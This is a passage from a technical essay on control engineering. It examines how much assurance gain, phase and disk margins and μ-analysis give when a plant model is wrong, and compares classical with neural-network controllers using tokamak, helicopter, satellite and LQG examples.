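# How much assurance classical robustness certificates give when the plant model is wrong

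## Feedback loops, plant models and the claim that classical controllers are certified

In control engineering, a robustness certificate is a proof that a controller will keep a physical system stable, or meet a performance bound, even if the system differs within stated limits from the mathematical model used to design the controller. Engineers can write such proofs for the linear controllers that steer aircraft and position disk-drive heads, so those controllers have a reputation for being certified. Most neural-network controllers have no such proof and are seen as uncertified. But the guarantee applies to a real machine only if the machine stays within the range of model error that the proof assumes, and mathematics alone cannot establish that it does.

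### The plant and its model

Engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*, whether it is a rocket, a disk drive or a plasma. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into commands to it. University of Minnesota course notes on classical control describe the principle of feedback as measuring how the system behaves, comparing that with how it should behave, and acting on the comparison. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because each command affects the plant, which in turn affects the next measurement.

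A tokamak is a good example, partly because engineers have recently used classical and neural controllers on the same one. The machine holds a ring of hot plasma in a magnetic field. Stretching the plasma vertically improves confinement but makes it unstable, so any small displacement up or down grows exponentially unless something pushes the plasma back. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, compare three controllers for this job on a machine that the Chinese company ENN runs. Each controller reads the plasma's height and sets the voltage on a coil that pushes the plasma back.

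Feedback can create an instability as well as cure one, because every correction arrives a little late. If the plant is oscillating and the correction lags by half a cycle, it pushes with the motion instead of against it. If the correction is also strong enough, each swing is larger than the last. Stability margins measure how much extra strength or lag a loop can take before this happens.

Nobody designs against the plant itself. Engineers design against a *nominal model*, the single mathematical description they have settled on. For EXL-50U, the physics of the coils, metal plates, vessel and plasma gives Xing and colleagues a linear model with 386 state variables, essentially electric currents. For one of their controllers they cut this to two, the plasma's height and its rate of change, and the plant became

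G(s) = k / ((s − P₁)(s − P₂)).

An expression like this is a *transfer function*. It relates the input of a linear system (here coil voltage) to its output (here height) as a function of a complex number s. The *poles* are the values of s at which the denominator is zero, and each pole p contributes a motion proportional to e^(pt). P₁ is positive, so its motion grows, while P₂ is negative, so its motion dies away. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the *frequency response* G(jω). If the input to a stable system is a sine wave of frequency ω, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by |G(jω)| and its phase shifted by the angle of G(jω).

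The tokamak still has the dynamics described by the 384 states removed from the equations, and these are now *unmodeled dynamics*. By the measure that Xing and colleagues use, the reduction discards about 6 per cent of the stable part of the response. That is small, but it is relative to the 386-state model, and the tokamak may well do things that this model omits too.

### Gain margin and phase margin

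The *loop transfer function* L = PK is the product of the plant's transfer function P and the controller's, K, and describes one trip around the loop. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) represents model error by multiplying L by a factor f, so that the real loop is fL where the designer assumed L. The model is right when f = 1. As f moves away from 1, the loop stays stable until fL(jω) = −1 at some frequency ω. At that frequency, the signal returns from its trip with the same size and the opposite sign, the comparison step reverses the sign again, and the oscillation sustains itself.

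The *gain margin* is how far f can vary as a positive real number, which covers a plant that responds more strongly or more weakly than its model. The *phase margin* is how far f can vary as a pure shift in angle, which is the effect of a delay at any one frequency.

Seiler and colleagues work an example in which the controller simply multiplies the error by 25:

L(s) = 25 / (s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

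Substituting s = jω gives the denominator (10 − 10ω²) + j(10ω − ω³). The gain margin is measured at the frequency where L is a negative real number, since only there can a change in gain alone bring L to −1. The imaginary part vanishes at ω² = 10, or 3.16 radians per second. The denominator is then 10 − 100 = −90, and L is −25/90, about −0.278. Multiplying L by 90/25 brings it to −1, so the upper gain margin is 3.6. There is no lower limit, because the loop stays stable however weak the response becomes.

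The phase margin is measured at the frequency where L has size exactly 1, because a pure shift in angle can bring L to −1 only there. That frequency is 1.78 radians per second, where the angle of L is −150.9°. A further lag of 29.1° would take it to −180°, so the phase margin is 29.1°. At this frequency, that lag equals a delay of about 0.28 seconds, so a slow computer that added that much delay would bring the loop to the edge of instability.

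With no model error, the closed loop has poles at −9.33 and −0.33 ± 1.91j, so it is stable. But the complex pair makes it oscillate after a disturbance, with a period of about 3.3 seconds and each cycle roughly a third the size of the one before.

The gain margin and the phase margin each account for only one kind of error at a time, but a real plant can be wrong in gain and phase together. The *disk margin* covers this combined error.

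### The 6 dB and 45° convention

Engineers usually quote gains in decibels, where a factor of g is 20 log₁₀(g) dB. Doubling the gain is therefore a change of about 6 dB, halving it is about −6 dB, and the example's factor of 3.6 is 11.1 dB. Designers customarily require a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45°. The example loop easily meets the gain requirement but does not meet the phase requirement.

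In military aviation, the stability-margin requirement comes from a flight-control specification long known as MIL-F-9490D. *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) gives it as a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45° at the most critical configuration and flight condition. Up to half of that margin may be lost when engineers test the effect of large uncertainties in the aircraft's response. An E revision replaced the D revision in April 2008, and the industry standard AS94900 later superseded the E revision, according to EverySpec's catalogue entry for *MIL-DTL-9490E, Detail Specification* (2008). The revised edition of that standard is SAE International's *AS94900A Vehicle Management Systems* (2018). In process control, O'Reilly's *7.8. Summary*, the end of a textbook chapter, recommends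 a gain margin of at least 2.5 (8 dB) and a phase margin of at least 60°.

No theorem singles out either pair of numbers. They are working rules, and the direct evidence for them can be modest. Mansur and colleagues optimized two control designs for a US Army research helicopter, one to the standard margins and one to relaxed margins (4 dB of gain instead of 6) in exchange for better gust rejection. Two pilots flew both and found the standard design more natural and predictable, and the relaxed one nervous. The test was small and concerned handling more than survival. More importantly here, Seiler and colleagues say that 6 dB and 45° suffice only if the critical frequencies (3.16 and 1.78 radians per second in the example) fall where the design model is relatively accurate.

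### What a neural policy is

A *neural policy* is a neural network that acts as a controller. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward, or by imitating an existing controller. The EXL-50U work compares one with two classical laws. The tokamak's everyday controller is a PID law, which multiplies the height error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change by three gains and adds the results. The *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is the formula u = −Kx, which here means multiplying the height and its rate of change by two fixed numbers and adding. The engineer chooses penalties for error and for effort, then solves an equation for the K that is optimal for the two-state model.

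The neural policy passes the measured height through four layers of 256 units, with roughly 200,000 adjustable weights, and outputs a voltage between −180 and +180 volts. Xing and colleagues trained it for 100,000 simulated steps on the full-order model, rewarding it whenever the plasma moved closer to the midplane. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes a network that handles more of the control task. It takes raw readings from magnetic probes, loops and coils and outputs actuator commands, replacing both the usual shape-reconstruction software and the PID controllers that follow it.

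A neural network's nonlinearity matters more than its size. Doubling the input to a linear law doubles the output, so one frequency response describes it for large and small signals. (Strictly, even the PID law stops being linear once it hits the coil's voltage limit.) A network's response changes with the size of the signal and with the operating point, so no single L(jω) gives a margin. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) therefore notes that the traditional stability conditions for linear systems do not directly apply.

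### The claim, premise by premise

The contrast between certified and uncertified controllers turns up mostly in the introductions to papers on neural control. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, set classical controllers, which engineers can analyse with established tools, against neural ones, which are "nonlinear and high-dimensional, and hence difficult to certify". *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) names the lack of formal guarantees as the main drawback of putting a network in the loop. Neither paper goes on to argue for a difference in kind. Someone who wanted to would need something like this:

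1. Classical controllers carry proofs of robustness.
2. Neural policies carry none.
3. The proofs transfer to hardware.
4. So the two differ in kind, and not merely in degree.

Theorems support premise 1. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of lecture notes, writes the true plant as H(jω) = (1 + δ)H₀(jω), where H₀ is the nominal model and δ is a relative error that may vary with frequency. The allowed values of δ generate a set of plants called the *uncertainty set*. If the penalties on error and effort are positive and there are no cross-terms between them, an LQR loop stays stable for every δ whose real part is at least −0.5. A pure phase shift φ gives δ a real part of cos φ − 1, so the loop tolerates shifts of up to 60°. A pure change of gain by a factor g gives δ = g − 1, so the loop tolerates any gain factor of one half or more. Both margins exceed the military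 requirement. The theorem assumes that the controller can measure every state of the model, but in practice it usually measures only a few, according to the same notes.

Not every classical controller is certified. Xing and colleagues describe the PID law on EXL-50U as model-free. Its gains did not come from a model, so the design came with no certificate. In one recent run of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical position accounted for 77 per cent of those. The experiments were demanding and the controller is only one possible cause, but the example shows that an old, simple control law can be in use without a proof. The model errors that a margin leaves out also bear on premise 1, as do the limits on how much error any controller can tolerate.

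Detailleur and colleagues point out that deciding whether a loop containing even a single neuron is stable is NP-hard in general, so no known method settles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This makes premise 2 look strong, but it is a worst-case result and leaves room for proofs about particular networks. The main evidence on premise 2 comes from certificates like the one in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, where Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) train a network under a guaranteed margin. They have aviation in mind, where regulators commonly state robustness requirements as gain and phase margins.

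Measurements can also substitute for a missing proof. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) offers no formal guarantee but reports frequency responses measured on the real machine. The neural controllers stayed stable from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz on every axis, though they were slightly less robust overall than the proprietary controller they mimic.

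Premise 3 assumes that the real plant lies inside the uncertainty set, which may be called the *coverage assumption*. This is an empirical claim, and engineers can sometimes check it. Before comparing their two designs, Mansur and colleagues measured the helicopter's margins in flight with a baseline set of gains. In roll, the model predicted a gain margin of 7.3 dB and the measured margin was 7.0 dB. In yaw, the model predicted 13.2 dB but the measured margin was only 5.5 dB, because the aircraft had a dynamic mode that the model did not contain. The yaw loop was stable, but its margin fell short of the 6 dB requirement, even though the predicted margin was more than twice that requirement.

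In a similar case, Xing and colleagues had to multiply the simulated height of the tokamak plasma by 2.6 for one discharge and by 2.3 for another to match the experiment. Scaling the height scales the loop gain by the same factor, so the simulation's loop gain was off by 8.3 and 7.2 dB, both more than the customary 6 dB margin. Without the correction, the simulation of the second discharge tended towards large excursions or loss of control, while the real plasma's oscillation stayed bounded.

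The hardware stayed stable in those cases. The stronger evidence on premise 3 comes from flight vehicles that failed because their designers had the wrong model, and from adaptive controllers whose stability proofs no longer held once the plant contained unmodeled dynamics. How engineers choose the assumed range of error is also relevant to the premise.

Premise 4 is the conclusion, and it depends on whether the other three premises hold and on how much an operating record can count as evidence. The neural policy on EXL-50U had no certificate when Xing and colleagues gave it control of real plasma in more than ten discharges. It kept the vertical position stable whenever it had control. In the seven discharges they analysed closely, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to the PID law's, and it used less coil effort. Anyone who holds premise 4 has to explain why that record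 is weaker evidence than a theorem about a two-state model.

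## What a stability margin proves and which model errors it leaves out

A robustness certificate proves that the controller K keeps the loop stable for every plant P in the uncertainty set. It applies to the hardware only under the coverage assumption, which is that the real plant belongs to that set. If the real loop goes unstable, the theorem is still true, but some assumption about the hardware was false. The certificate doesn't establish whether the loop is stable for a plant outside the set.

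According to Lehtomaki's *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis* (1981), one can calculate exactly how close a model of the loop is to instability, but whether the tolerated errors include those to expect in a particular machine depends on the machine's physics and on the simplifications in its model. Lehtomaki adds that a model usually holds only for inputs below some size and within some band of frequencies, and that modellers rarely state these limits because there is "no 'truth in modelling' law in systems theory".

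A proof can cover infinitely many plants because it only has to rule out the onset of instability. The nominal model's closed-loop poles all have negative real parts, and they move continuously as the plant changes gradually. The loop can therefore become unstable only if a pole crosses the imaginary axis at some point s = jω. At that point, the model-error factor f meets the condition for sustained oscillation, 1 + fL(jω) = 0, so the proof has to show that no f in the set solves this equation at any frequency. MIT's lecture notes call this the zero exclusion principle. The set must also be in one piece and contain the nominal model, so that gradual changes within the set can lead from that model to every other plant.

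### The disk margin and the smallest destabilizing error

The disk margin applies this test to every complex number f in a region around 1. Seiler and colleagues describe the region by

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with |δ| < α.

Here δ is a complex number that measures the error, and δ = 0 gives f = 1. The number α sets the size of the region, and the skew σ tilts it towards gain increases or decreases. With σ = 0, the formula reduces to f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), and the gain can rise or fall by the same factor.

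Putting this f into 1 + fL = 0 and clearing the fraction gives

1 + L + δ[½(1 − σ)L − ½(1 + σ)] = 0.

Now divide by 1 + L. The sensitivity function is S = 1/(1 + L), so L/(1 + L) is 1 − S, and the equation becomes

δ(S + (σ − 1)/2) = 1.

At each frequency, then, exactly one δ puts a pole on the imaginary axis, and its size is 1/|S + (σ − 1)/2|. The loop is most vulnerable at the frequency where this size is smallest, so the disk margin is

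α_max = 1 / ‖S + (σ − 1)/2‖,

where the double bars mean the largest absolute value over all frequencies. With σ = 1 this is 1/‖S‖, which is also the shortest distance between −1 and the curve that L(jω) traces in the complex plane. That is why a large peak in S means a small margin.

The same calculation identifies the error that brings the loop to the point of sustained oscillation. If |S + (σ − 1)/2| peaks at the frequency ω₀, that error is the factor f₀ obtained from δ₀ = 1/(S(jω₀) + (σ − 1)/2). Because f₀ lies on the edge of the region, enlarging the region would include a destabilizing plant.

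For the earlier example loop, L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), with σ = 0, |S − ½| peaks at 2.18, so α_max is 0.46. The gain alone can vary by a factor of 0.63 to 1.59, or about 4 dB either way, and the phase alone by 25.8°. These ranges are narrower than the classical margins of 3.6 and 29.1° because they hold for every combination of gain and phase error inside the disk. The destabilizing factor, f₀ = 1.128 − 0.483j, adds 23 per cent more gain and 23° more lag, whereas a designer looking only at the gain margin would expect the loop to tolerate 260 per cent more gain.

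To represent the complex number f₀ as a physical component, Seiler and colleagues show how to build a stable linear system whose frequency response equals f₀ at the critical frequency and stays within the region at all others. In this example, the system is a first-order lag whose gain falls from 1.59 for slow signals to 0.63 for fast ones. Engineers can insert it into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see the effect of the worst tolerated error.

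Computing the margin separately at each frequency exposes weak spots that a single overall margin can't show. One of the loops that Seiler and colleagues examine has a resonance near 10 radians per second, well above the frequency where its loop gain passes through 1. Its margin is weak around that crossover, as expected, and also near the resonance.

### Passing 6 dB and 45° with almost no margin

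Measurements on hard disk drives show gain and phase errors occurring together, and good gain and phase margins do not protect against the combination. Seiler and colleagues construct a seventh-order loop with a phase margin of 45° and gain limits of 0.2 (−14 dB) and 2.1 (6.4 dB), which meets the customary 6 dB and 45° requirement.

The loop's Nyquist curve nevertheless passes close to −1. At about 2.35 radians per second, the published coefficients give L = −0.906 − 0.076j, which is only 0.12 from −1. Multiplying L by a factor with magnitude 1.10 and angle −4.8° brings it to −1. A plant with about 10 per cent more gain and 5° more lag than its model at that frequency would therefore bring the loop to the edge of instability. The loop can tolerate more than a doubling of gain if the phase is exactly right, or 45° of extra lag if the gain is exactly right.

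Seiler and colleagues call the example extreme and explain that engineers seldom met such loops in the past because controllers designed by hand on frequency plots had too few adjustable parameters to produce them. A computer searching over a rich class of controllers can improve the gain margin and the phase margin while making the loop more sensitive to simultaneous gain and phase errors. The disk margin reveals this problem immediately, so the example is mainly a reason to use a better margin.

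### Errors that grow with frequency

The disk margin allows the same size of error at every frequency. Models usually get worse as frequency rises, so engineers often describe the uncertainty set with a weight. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, use the set

P = P₀(1 + WΔ).

P₀ is the nominal model, and W is a chosen transfer function whose size at each frequency is the largest relative error there. Δ can be any stable system whose gain never exceeds 1. With T = P₀K/(1 + P₀K), the stability equation factors:

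1 + PK = (1 + P₀K)(1 + WTΔ).

The first factor cannot be zero on the imaginary axis, because the nominal loop is stable. The second cannot be zero there if |WT| is below 1 at every frequency. This is an instance of the *small gain theorem*. Under that theorem, a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1, because a signal then shrinks on every trip round the loop. The disk margin comes from a variation of the same theorem.

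The condition is exact for the set, because if |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, Dahleh and colleagues show how to construct a Δ in the set that destabilizes the loop. It may still be stricter than the real machine requires, because it must guarantee stability for every plant in the set, including models of arbitrarily high order and plants that could never exist.

Dahleh and colleagues illustrate the use of the weight with a motor that turns a flexible beam. They model the beam as rigid, with P₀ = 6.28/s², and choose the controller 500(s + 10)/(s + 100). In this model, the loop is stable for any positive gain and has a phase margin of 55°, which makes it an excellent design by the customary standard. They report that it performs poorly in practice because the controller is fast enough to excite the beam's bending, which the model omits.

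With a weight large enough to cover the bending, the original controller fails the small gain condition between 3 and 70 radians per second. A second controller passes, but its nominal response is a thousand times slower. The original controller's margins were correct for the rigid beam but gave no protection against an error of this size and frequency.

Requiring Δ to be stable adds a less obvious restriction, which is that every unstable pole of P must also be an unstable pole of P₀, in exactly the same place. For the simplified EXL-50U tokamak model, k/((s − P₁)(s − P₂)), this means that the set contains no unstable plasma whose growth rate differs even slightly from P₁. Engineers who doubt the growth rate need another kind of set. Dahleh and colleagues suggest, for example, P = P₀/(1 + WΔP₀), which lets unstable poles move. With P₀ = 1/s and W = −a, this set includes the plant 1/(s −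 a), which is unstable for positive a even though the nominal model has no growing motion.

### Two loops that are safe only one at a time

Most aircraft and spacecraft have several actuators, and engineers usually check them by varying one channel while holding the others at their nominal values. Doyle (1979), in *Robustness of multiloop linear feedback systems*, developed tools to replace this method. A simplified model of a spinning satellite, which NASA still teaches in an engineering course, showed why the new tools were needed.

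The satellite has two inputs and two outputs, and because it spins, each input affects both outputs. The controller feeds each output back to its own input with a gain of −1. If the loop is broken at either input while the other stays closed, the loop transfer function is 1/s. Its phase is −90° at every frequency, so no positive gain can make the loop unstable and the phase margin is 90°. The disk margin for one channel is just as good, since the loop stays stable when multiplied by any factor f with a positive real part.

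Now let the real gains of the two inputs be 1 + d₁ and 1 + d₂. With the satellite's spin parameter set to 10, the closed loop obeys

x₁′ = −(1 + d₁)x₁ − 10d₁x₂
x₂′ = 10d₂x₁ − (1 + d₂)x₂,

where the prime means rate of change. If both gains are exact, the cross terms vanish and each variable decays by itself. The feedback cancels the coupling that the spin creates. An error in a channel leaves ten times that error uncancelled.

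The closed-loop poles are the roots of

s² + (2 + d₁ + d₂)s + (1 + d₁ + d₂ + 101d₁d₂) = 0,

and the loop is stable only if both the coefficient of s and the constant term are positive. With d₂ = 0 the constant term is 1 + d₁, which stays positive for every positive gain, as the single-loop test promised. With gains of 0.9 and 1.1, however, d₁ = −0.1 and d₂ = 0.1, and the constant term is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01. The satellite is unstable. The pole on the wrong side is at about 0.005, so the motion grows slowly, by a factor of e every 200 seconds.

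The product term represents a path from x₁ to x₂ and back. Varying one channel leaves the other error at zero and cuts this path, so testing one loop at a time can never reveal it. If both gains are 10 per cent high, the constant term is 2.21 and the loop is stable. The danger arises when the actuators err in opposite directions, which could easily happen with both within 10 per cent of specification.

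### The structured singular value

The repair is to vary all the channels together. Give each channel its own factor fᵢ with its own error δᵢ, and collect the errors on the diagonal of a matrix Δ. The rest of the loop becomes one stable system M that feeds Δ and receives its output. A pole reaches the imaginary axis exactly when

det(I − M(jω)Δ) = 0,

which is the matrix version of the single-loop equation 1 − Mδ = 0. At each frequency, find the smallest Δ that satisfies it, where the size of Δ is its largest |δᵢ|. The *structured singular value*, written μ, is 1 divided by that size, and the multi-loop disk margin is 1 divided by the peak of μ over frequency.

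For the satellite, the multi-loop margin at the inputs is 0.0997, which guarantees stability for independent gains between 0.905 and 1.105. The single-loop test gave an unlimited range. Seiler and colleagues find that the margin halves to 0.0498, or roughly 5 per cent in each gain, if the outputs can also be wrong.

Seiler and colleagues give a less contrived example, a controller for an aircraft's pitch and vertical acceleration, in which the margin shrinks by a more ordinary amount. With one error at the plant input, they compute a safe gain range of 0.442 to 2.263. When they add independent errors in the vertical aerodynamic force and the pitching moment, the range narrows to between 0.648 and 1.544. This is still useful, but it allows less than 4 dB of gain change in either direction.

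μ is hard to compute exactly, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds. An upper bound on μ gives a lower bound on the margin, which is what a certificate needs. A lower bound on μ usually comes with a specific destabilizing error, so the gap between the bounds shows how much caution the method adds. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) reports that Doyle showed in 1982 that the standard upper bound is exact for three or fewer complex errors.

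The word "structured" refers to the zeros off the diagonal of Δ, which mean that an error in one actuator does not create a signal in another. Lehtomaki's thesis makes the general point that tests using the structure of the error can guarantee stability for larger errors than tests using only its size. But the guarantee depends on the assumed structure matching the hardware. If a shared power supply links two actuators in a way that the diagonal form rules out, the actual error is outside the set the proof covers.

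### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

The guaranteed margins of a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) loop that measures every state also hold when several input channels change at once. Safonov and Fan credit P. K. Wong's 1975 master's thesis with proving this for the loop's gain tolerance. A year later, Michael Safonov and Michael Athans proved it for the loop's 60° tolerance of phase shifts. Such a loop therefore cannot have the satellite's weakness at its inputs.

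When sensors do not measure every state, engineers usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the plant model alongside the real plant and corrects it with the available measurements. Feeding these estimates into the LQR law gives the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) regulator. It is the optimal controller for a linear plant with random noise of known statistics, and control theorists expected a great deal of it in the early 1970s.

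Safonov and Fan attribute two early disappointments in control design to neglect of multi-channel stability margins. In a design study for the Trident submarine, an LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in nonlinear simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended by recommending that engineers modify the theoretical design with pragmatic techniques.

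In 1978 Doyle showed that the problem was not confined to particular projects. His example has two states and one input:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w.

The controller measures only x₁, with some noise. The term w is a random disturbance, and m is the actual input gain, which the design assumes is 1. The designer chooses a penalty q on the squared error (x₁ + x₂)² and assumes a disturbance intensity n. The optimal control gain, which multiplies the sum of the two state estimates, is k = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is h = 2 + √(4 + n).

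The closed loop has four poles, two from the plant and two from the filter. For stability, every coefficient of the polynomial that determines them must be positive, and m appears in only two:

coefficient of s: k + h − 4 + 2(m − 1)kh
constant term: 1 + (1 − m)kh.

The constant term requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(kh). Both k and h exceed 4, so the loop cannot tolerate a gain increase of 6.25 per cent for any choice of q and n. With q = n = 1, the full stability conditions allow m to range only from 0.92 to 1.056. Larger values of q and n narrow this range. If both are 100 million, k and h are about 10,000, and a gain increase of a little over one part in 100 million destabilizes the loop. The coefficient of s limits gain decreases, and this limit on m also approaches 1 as k and h grow together.

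With both states measured exactly and the same control gain k, the poles are the roots of s² + (mk − 2)s + 1. This loop is stable for every m above 2/k, which is always less than one half, and there is no upper limit. At q = 1 the lower limit is 0.47. The plant and the feedback gains are the same with and without the filter, so the difference in tolerance comes entirely from the filter. Its model assumes m = 1, so when the real m differs, the filter feeds back state estimates computed with the wrong value of m.

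Not every LQG design is fragile. In this example, designing the filter for a strong disturbance that enters only at the plant's input brings the margins back close to those of LQR. But the example shows that LQG does not guarantee robustness in general. An engineer cannot infer robustness from a controller's optimality or from a theorem that assumes perfect measurements, and has to compute the margins of the loop that will actually run.

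### Saturation, rate limits and gains that vary

The errors considered so far have all been linear and time-invariant, meaning that their response is proportional to the signal and does not change over time. Actuators have neither property. A valve has a maximum opening, and a control surface has a maximum speed.

If the plant is unstable, actuator saturation can cause loss of control however large the stability margin is. Take the plant x′ = x + u with the controller u = −10x. The loop transfer function is 10/(s − 1). The closed loop stays stable when the gain is multiplied by any factor above one tenth, and its phase margin is 84°. Now suppose the actuator limits u to between −1 and 1. Once x exceeds 1, x′ is positive whatever the controller commands, and x grows without limit. In the EXL-50U tokamak, the plasma is likewise unstable and the coil that controls it has a voltage limit.

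A rate limit leaves small commands unchanged but delays large ones, and the lag grows with the size of the command. If the peak rate of a sine-wave command is more than about twice the actuator's top speed, the actuator moves back and forth at full speed, tracing a triangle wave that lags the command. From the geometry, the lag reaches 45° when the peak rate is 2.2 times the top speed, and it approaches 90° for larger commands. A loop with the customary 45° phase margin could therefore lose all of it in one violent manoeuvre, and a test with small signals would not reveal the problem.

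A parameter that varies over time can also make a loop unstable, even if the loop is stable at every fixed value. The loop 1/(s(s + 0.1)) has an infinite gain margin because it is stable for any constant positive gain. That margin doesn't cover a varying gain, and if the gain swings by 30 per cent either way at 2 radians per second, twice the loop's natural frequency, the loop's oscillations grow.

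The disk margin does better here, because the small gain theorem comes from nonlinear stability theory. Safonov and Fan trace its use there to work by Irwin Sandberg and George Zames in the mid-1960s. For a single loop it leads to the *circle criterion*, under which the gain may vary with time or signal size as long as the ratio of output to input always stays strictly inside the disk's gain range. The third-order example loop therefore tolerates any such variation between 0.63 and 1.59, though a constant gain may go up to 3.6. For the loop with the swinging gain, the disk range is only about 0.905 to 1.105, so a 30 per cent swing is well outside it.

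Safonov and Athans (1979) extended this approach to several loops in *A Multiloop Generalization of the Circle Criterion for Stability Margin Analysis*. Seiler and colleagues point to a more general framework, *integral quadratic constraints*, for assessing the effect of nonlinearities. Proofs can therefore cover saturation within limits. A saturating actuator's effective gain stays between 0.63 and 1.59 only while the controller commands less than about 1.6 times what the actuator can deliver. The certificate then needs a separate argument that the commands stay below that level, which a linear stability margin does not provide.

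### Errors in the controller itself

Hardware may not reproduce a controller exactly as designed, because computers round coefficients and electronic components drift. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) examined published controllers designed by the main robust and optimal methods, including one based on μ. They argued that vanishingly small changes in the controllers' coefficients would destabilize the loops.

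One published example uses the plant (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2) and a controller that maximizes the tolerance to gain increases. The loop stays stable when the gain rises by a factor of up to 3.5, but it becomes unstable if the gain falls below 0.9992 of its nominal value. Its phase margin is 0.17°.

Mäkilä objected to the result in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), arguing that the problem was already known in the literature, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that a different optimization criterion or a different implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four objections.

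The later evidence mostly favours Mäkilä on the examples. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio found that Keel and Bhattacharyya's original measure of fragility could be misleading by many orders of magnitude. The measure divides the absolute size of the smallest destabilizing change by the length of the whole coefficient vector. In one example, a controller for a magnetic suspension, the coefficients range from 1,468 to almost 8 × 10¹⁷. The smallest destabilizing change is about 1,179, nearly all of it in the coefficient of 1,468, which has to change by 80 per cent. Dividing by a vector length of about 8 × 10¹⁷ gives an apparent tolerance of 1.45 × 10⁻¹³ per cent. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage of its own value, the loop tolerated 6.58 per cent.

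A hardware test gave a similar result. *The robustness of H-infinity control* applied the original measure to the controller of a simple robot arm, and the measure predicted that the controller would be fragile. Closer study showed that only the leading coefficients were sensitive, and that they would have to change by far more than 1,000 per cent to destabilise the loop.

The controller for (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2) remains fragile on any measure. Moreira and Basilio put its tolerance at 0.0377 per cent, or 0.14 per cent after correcting an error in the published coefficients. They attribute this to the design criterion, which rewarded tolerance to gain increases and ignored gain decreases. Minimizing the peak of the sensitivity function instead gave them a first-order controller that tolerates changes of 14.2 per cent in every coefficient and gain factors from 0.75 to 1.50, though its phase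 margin is still only 19°.

Keel and Bhattacharyya observed that fragility usually shows up as extremely poor gain and phase margins. The two are connected because L = PK in a single loop, so a factor f has the same effect whether it multiplies the plant or the controller. A disk margin therefore already covers small controller errors, as long as they do not move any of the controller's unstable poles. For larger or more complicated errors, engineers can include the controller in the uncertainty set too. Dahleh and colleagues set this as an exercise, in which the real controller is (I − KWΔ)⁻¹K, W describes the effect of rounding, and the student has to find the condition for stability.

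## Why no controller can tolerate every model error

Moreira and Basilio designed their controller for (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2) to minimize the peak of the sensitivity function S, but the phase margin was only 19°. No linear controller can lower that peak. The plant has an unstable pole at s = 2 and a zero at s = 1, and in any stable loop S must equal 0 at the pole and 1 at the zero. These conditions force |S| to reach at least (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 at some frequency. A peak of 3 guarantees exactly the margins they obtained.

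Plants without such a zero have limits too.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

At each frequency, |S| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. Feedback helps where |S| is below 1 and does harm where |S| is above 1. If the closed loop is stable and L falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unstable poles of L, including any in the controller. Engineers call this the *Bode sensitivity integral*, after Hendrik Bode, whose 1945 book on feedback amplifiers dealt with the stable case. When L is stable the right-hand side is zero, so on a logarithmic scale the reduction at some frequencies exactly equals the amplification at others.

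The third-order example loop, L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), is open-loop stable. Its |S| is 0.29 for very slow disturbances, reaches 1 at 1.5 radians per second, peaks at about 2.5 near 2 radians per second and then falls back toward 1. The area between ln|S| and zero is about 1.56 on each side of 1.5 radians per second. Suppressing slow disturbances more strongly requires more amplification at other frequencies, which is called the waterbed effect.

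An unstable pole makes the bargain worse, because it adds πp of amplification that buys no reduction anywhere.

### Available bandwidth

Real hardware prevents a designer from making the amplification negligible by spreading it over an enormous frequency range, although the integral, which runs to infinite frequency, allows this. Gunter Stein, who worked on flight control at Honeywell, explained why in a 1989 lecture, printed as Stein (2003), *Respect the Unstable*. He calls the logarithm of sensitivity "dirt" and compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Keeping ln|S| at a small value ε requires L(jω) to stay near a circle of radius about 1 − ε around the point −1 over a wide range of frequencies. The loop gain therefore has to follow a precise curve, rather than simply decay, at frequencies where real hardware does not respond precisely.

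Stein therefore defines the *available bandwidth*, written Ω here, as the frequency up to which the engineer can keep the real loop close to its design. Above Ω, the engineer can guarantee only that the loop gain falls off quickly. In the weighted uncertainty set P₀(1 + WΔ), Ω is the frequency up to which |W| stays well below 1.

If |S| is close to 1 above Ω, the whole of Bode's integral has to come from the frequencies below it. For one unstable pole p,

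∫₀^Ω ln|S(jω)| dω ≈ πp.

The average of ln|S| over this band is then πp/Ω. A function's largest value is at least its average, so

peak |S| ≥ exp(πp/Ω).

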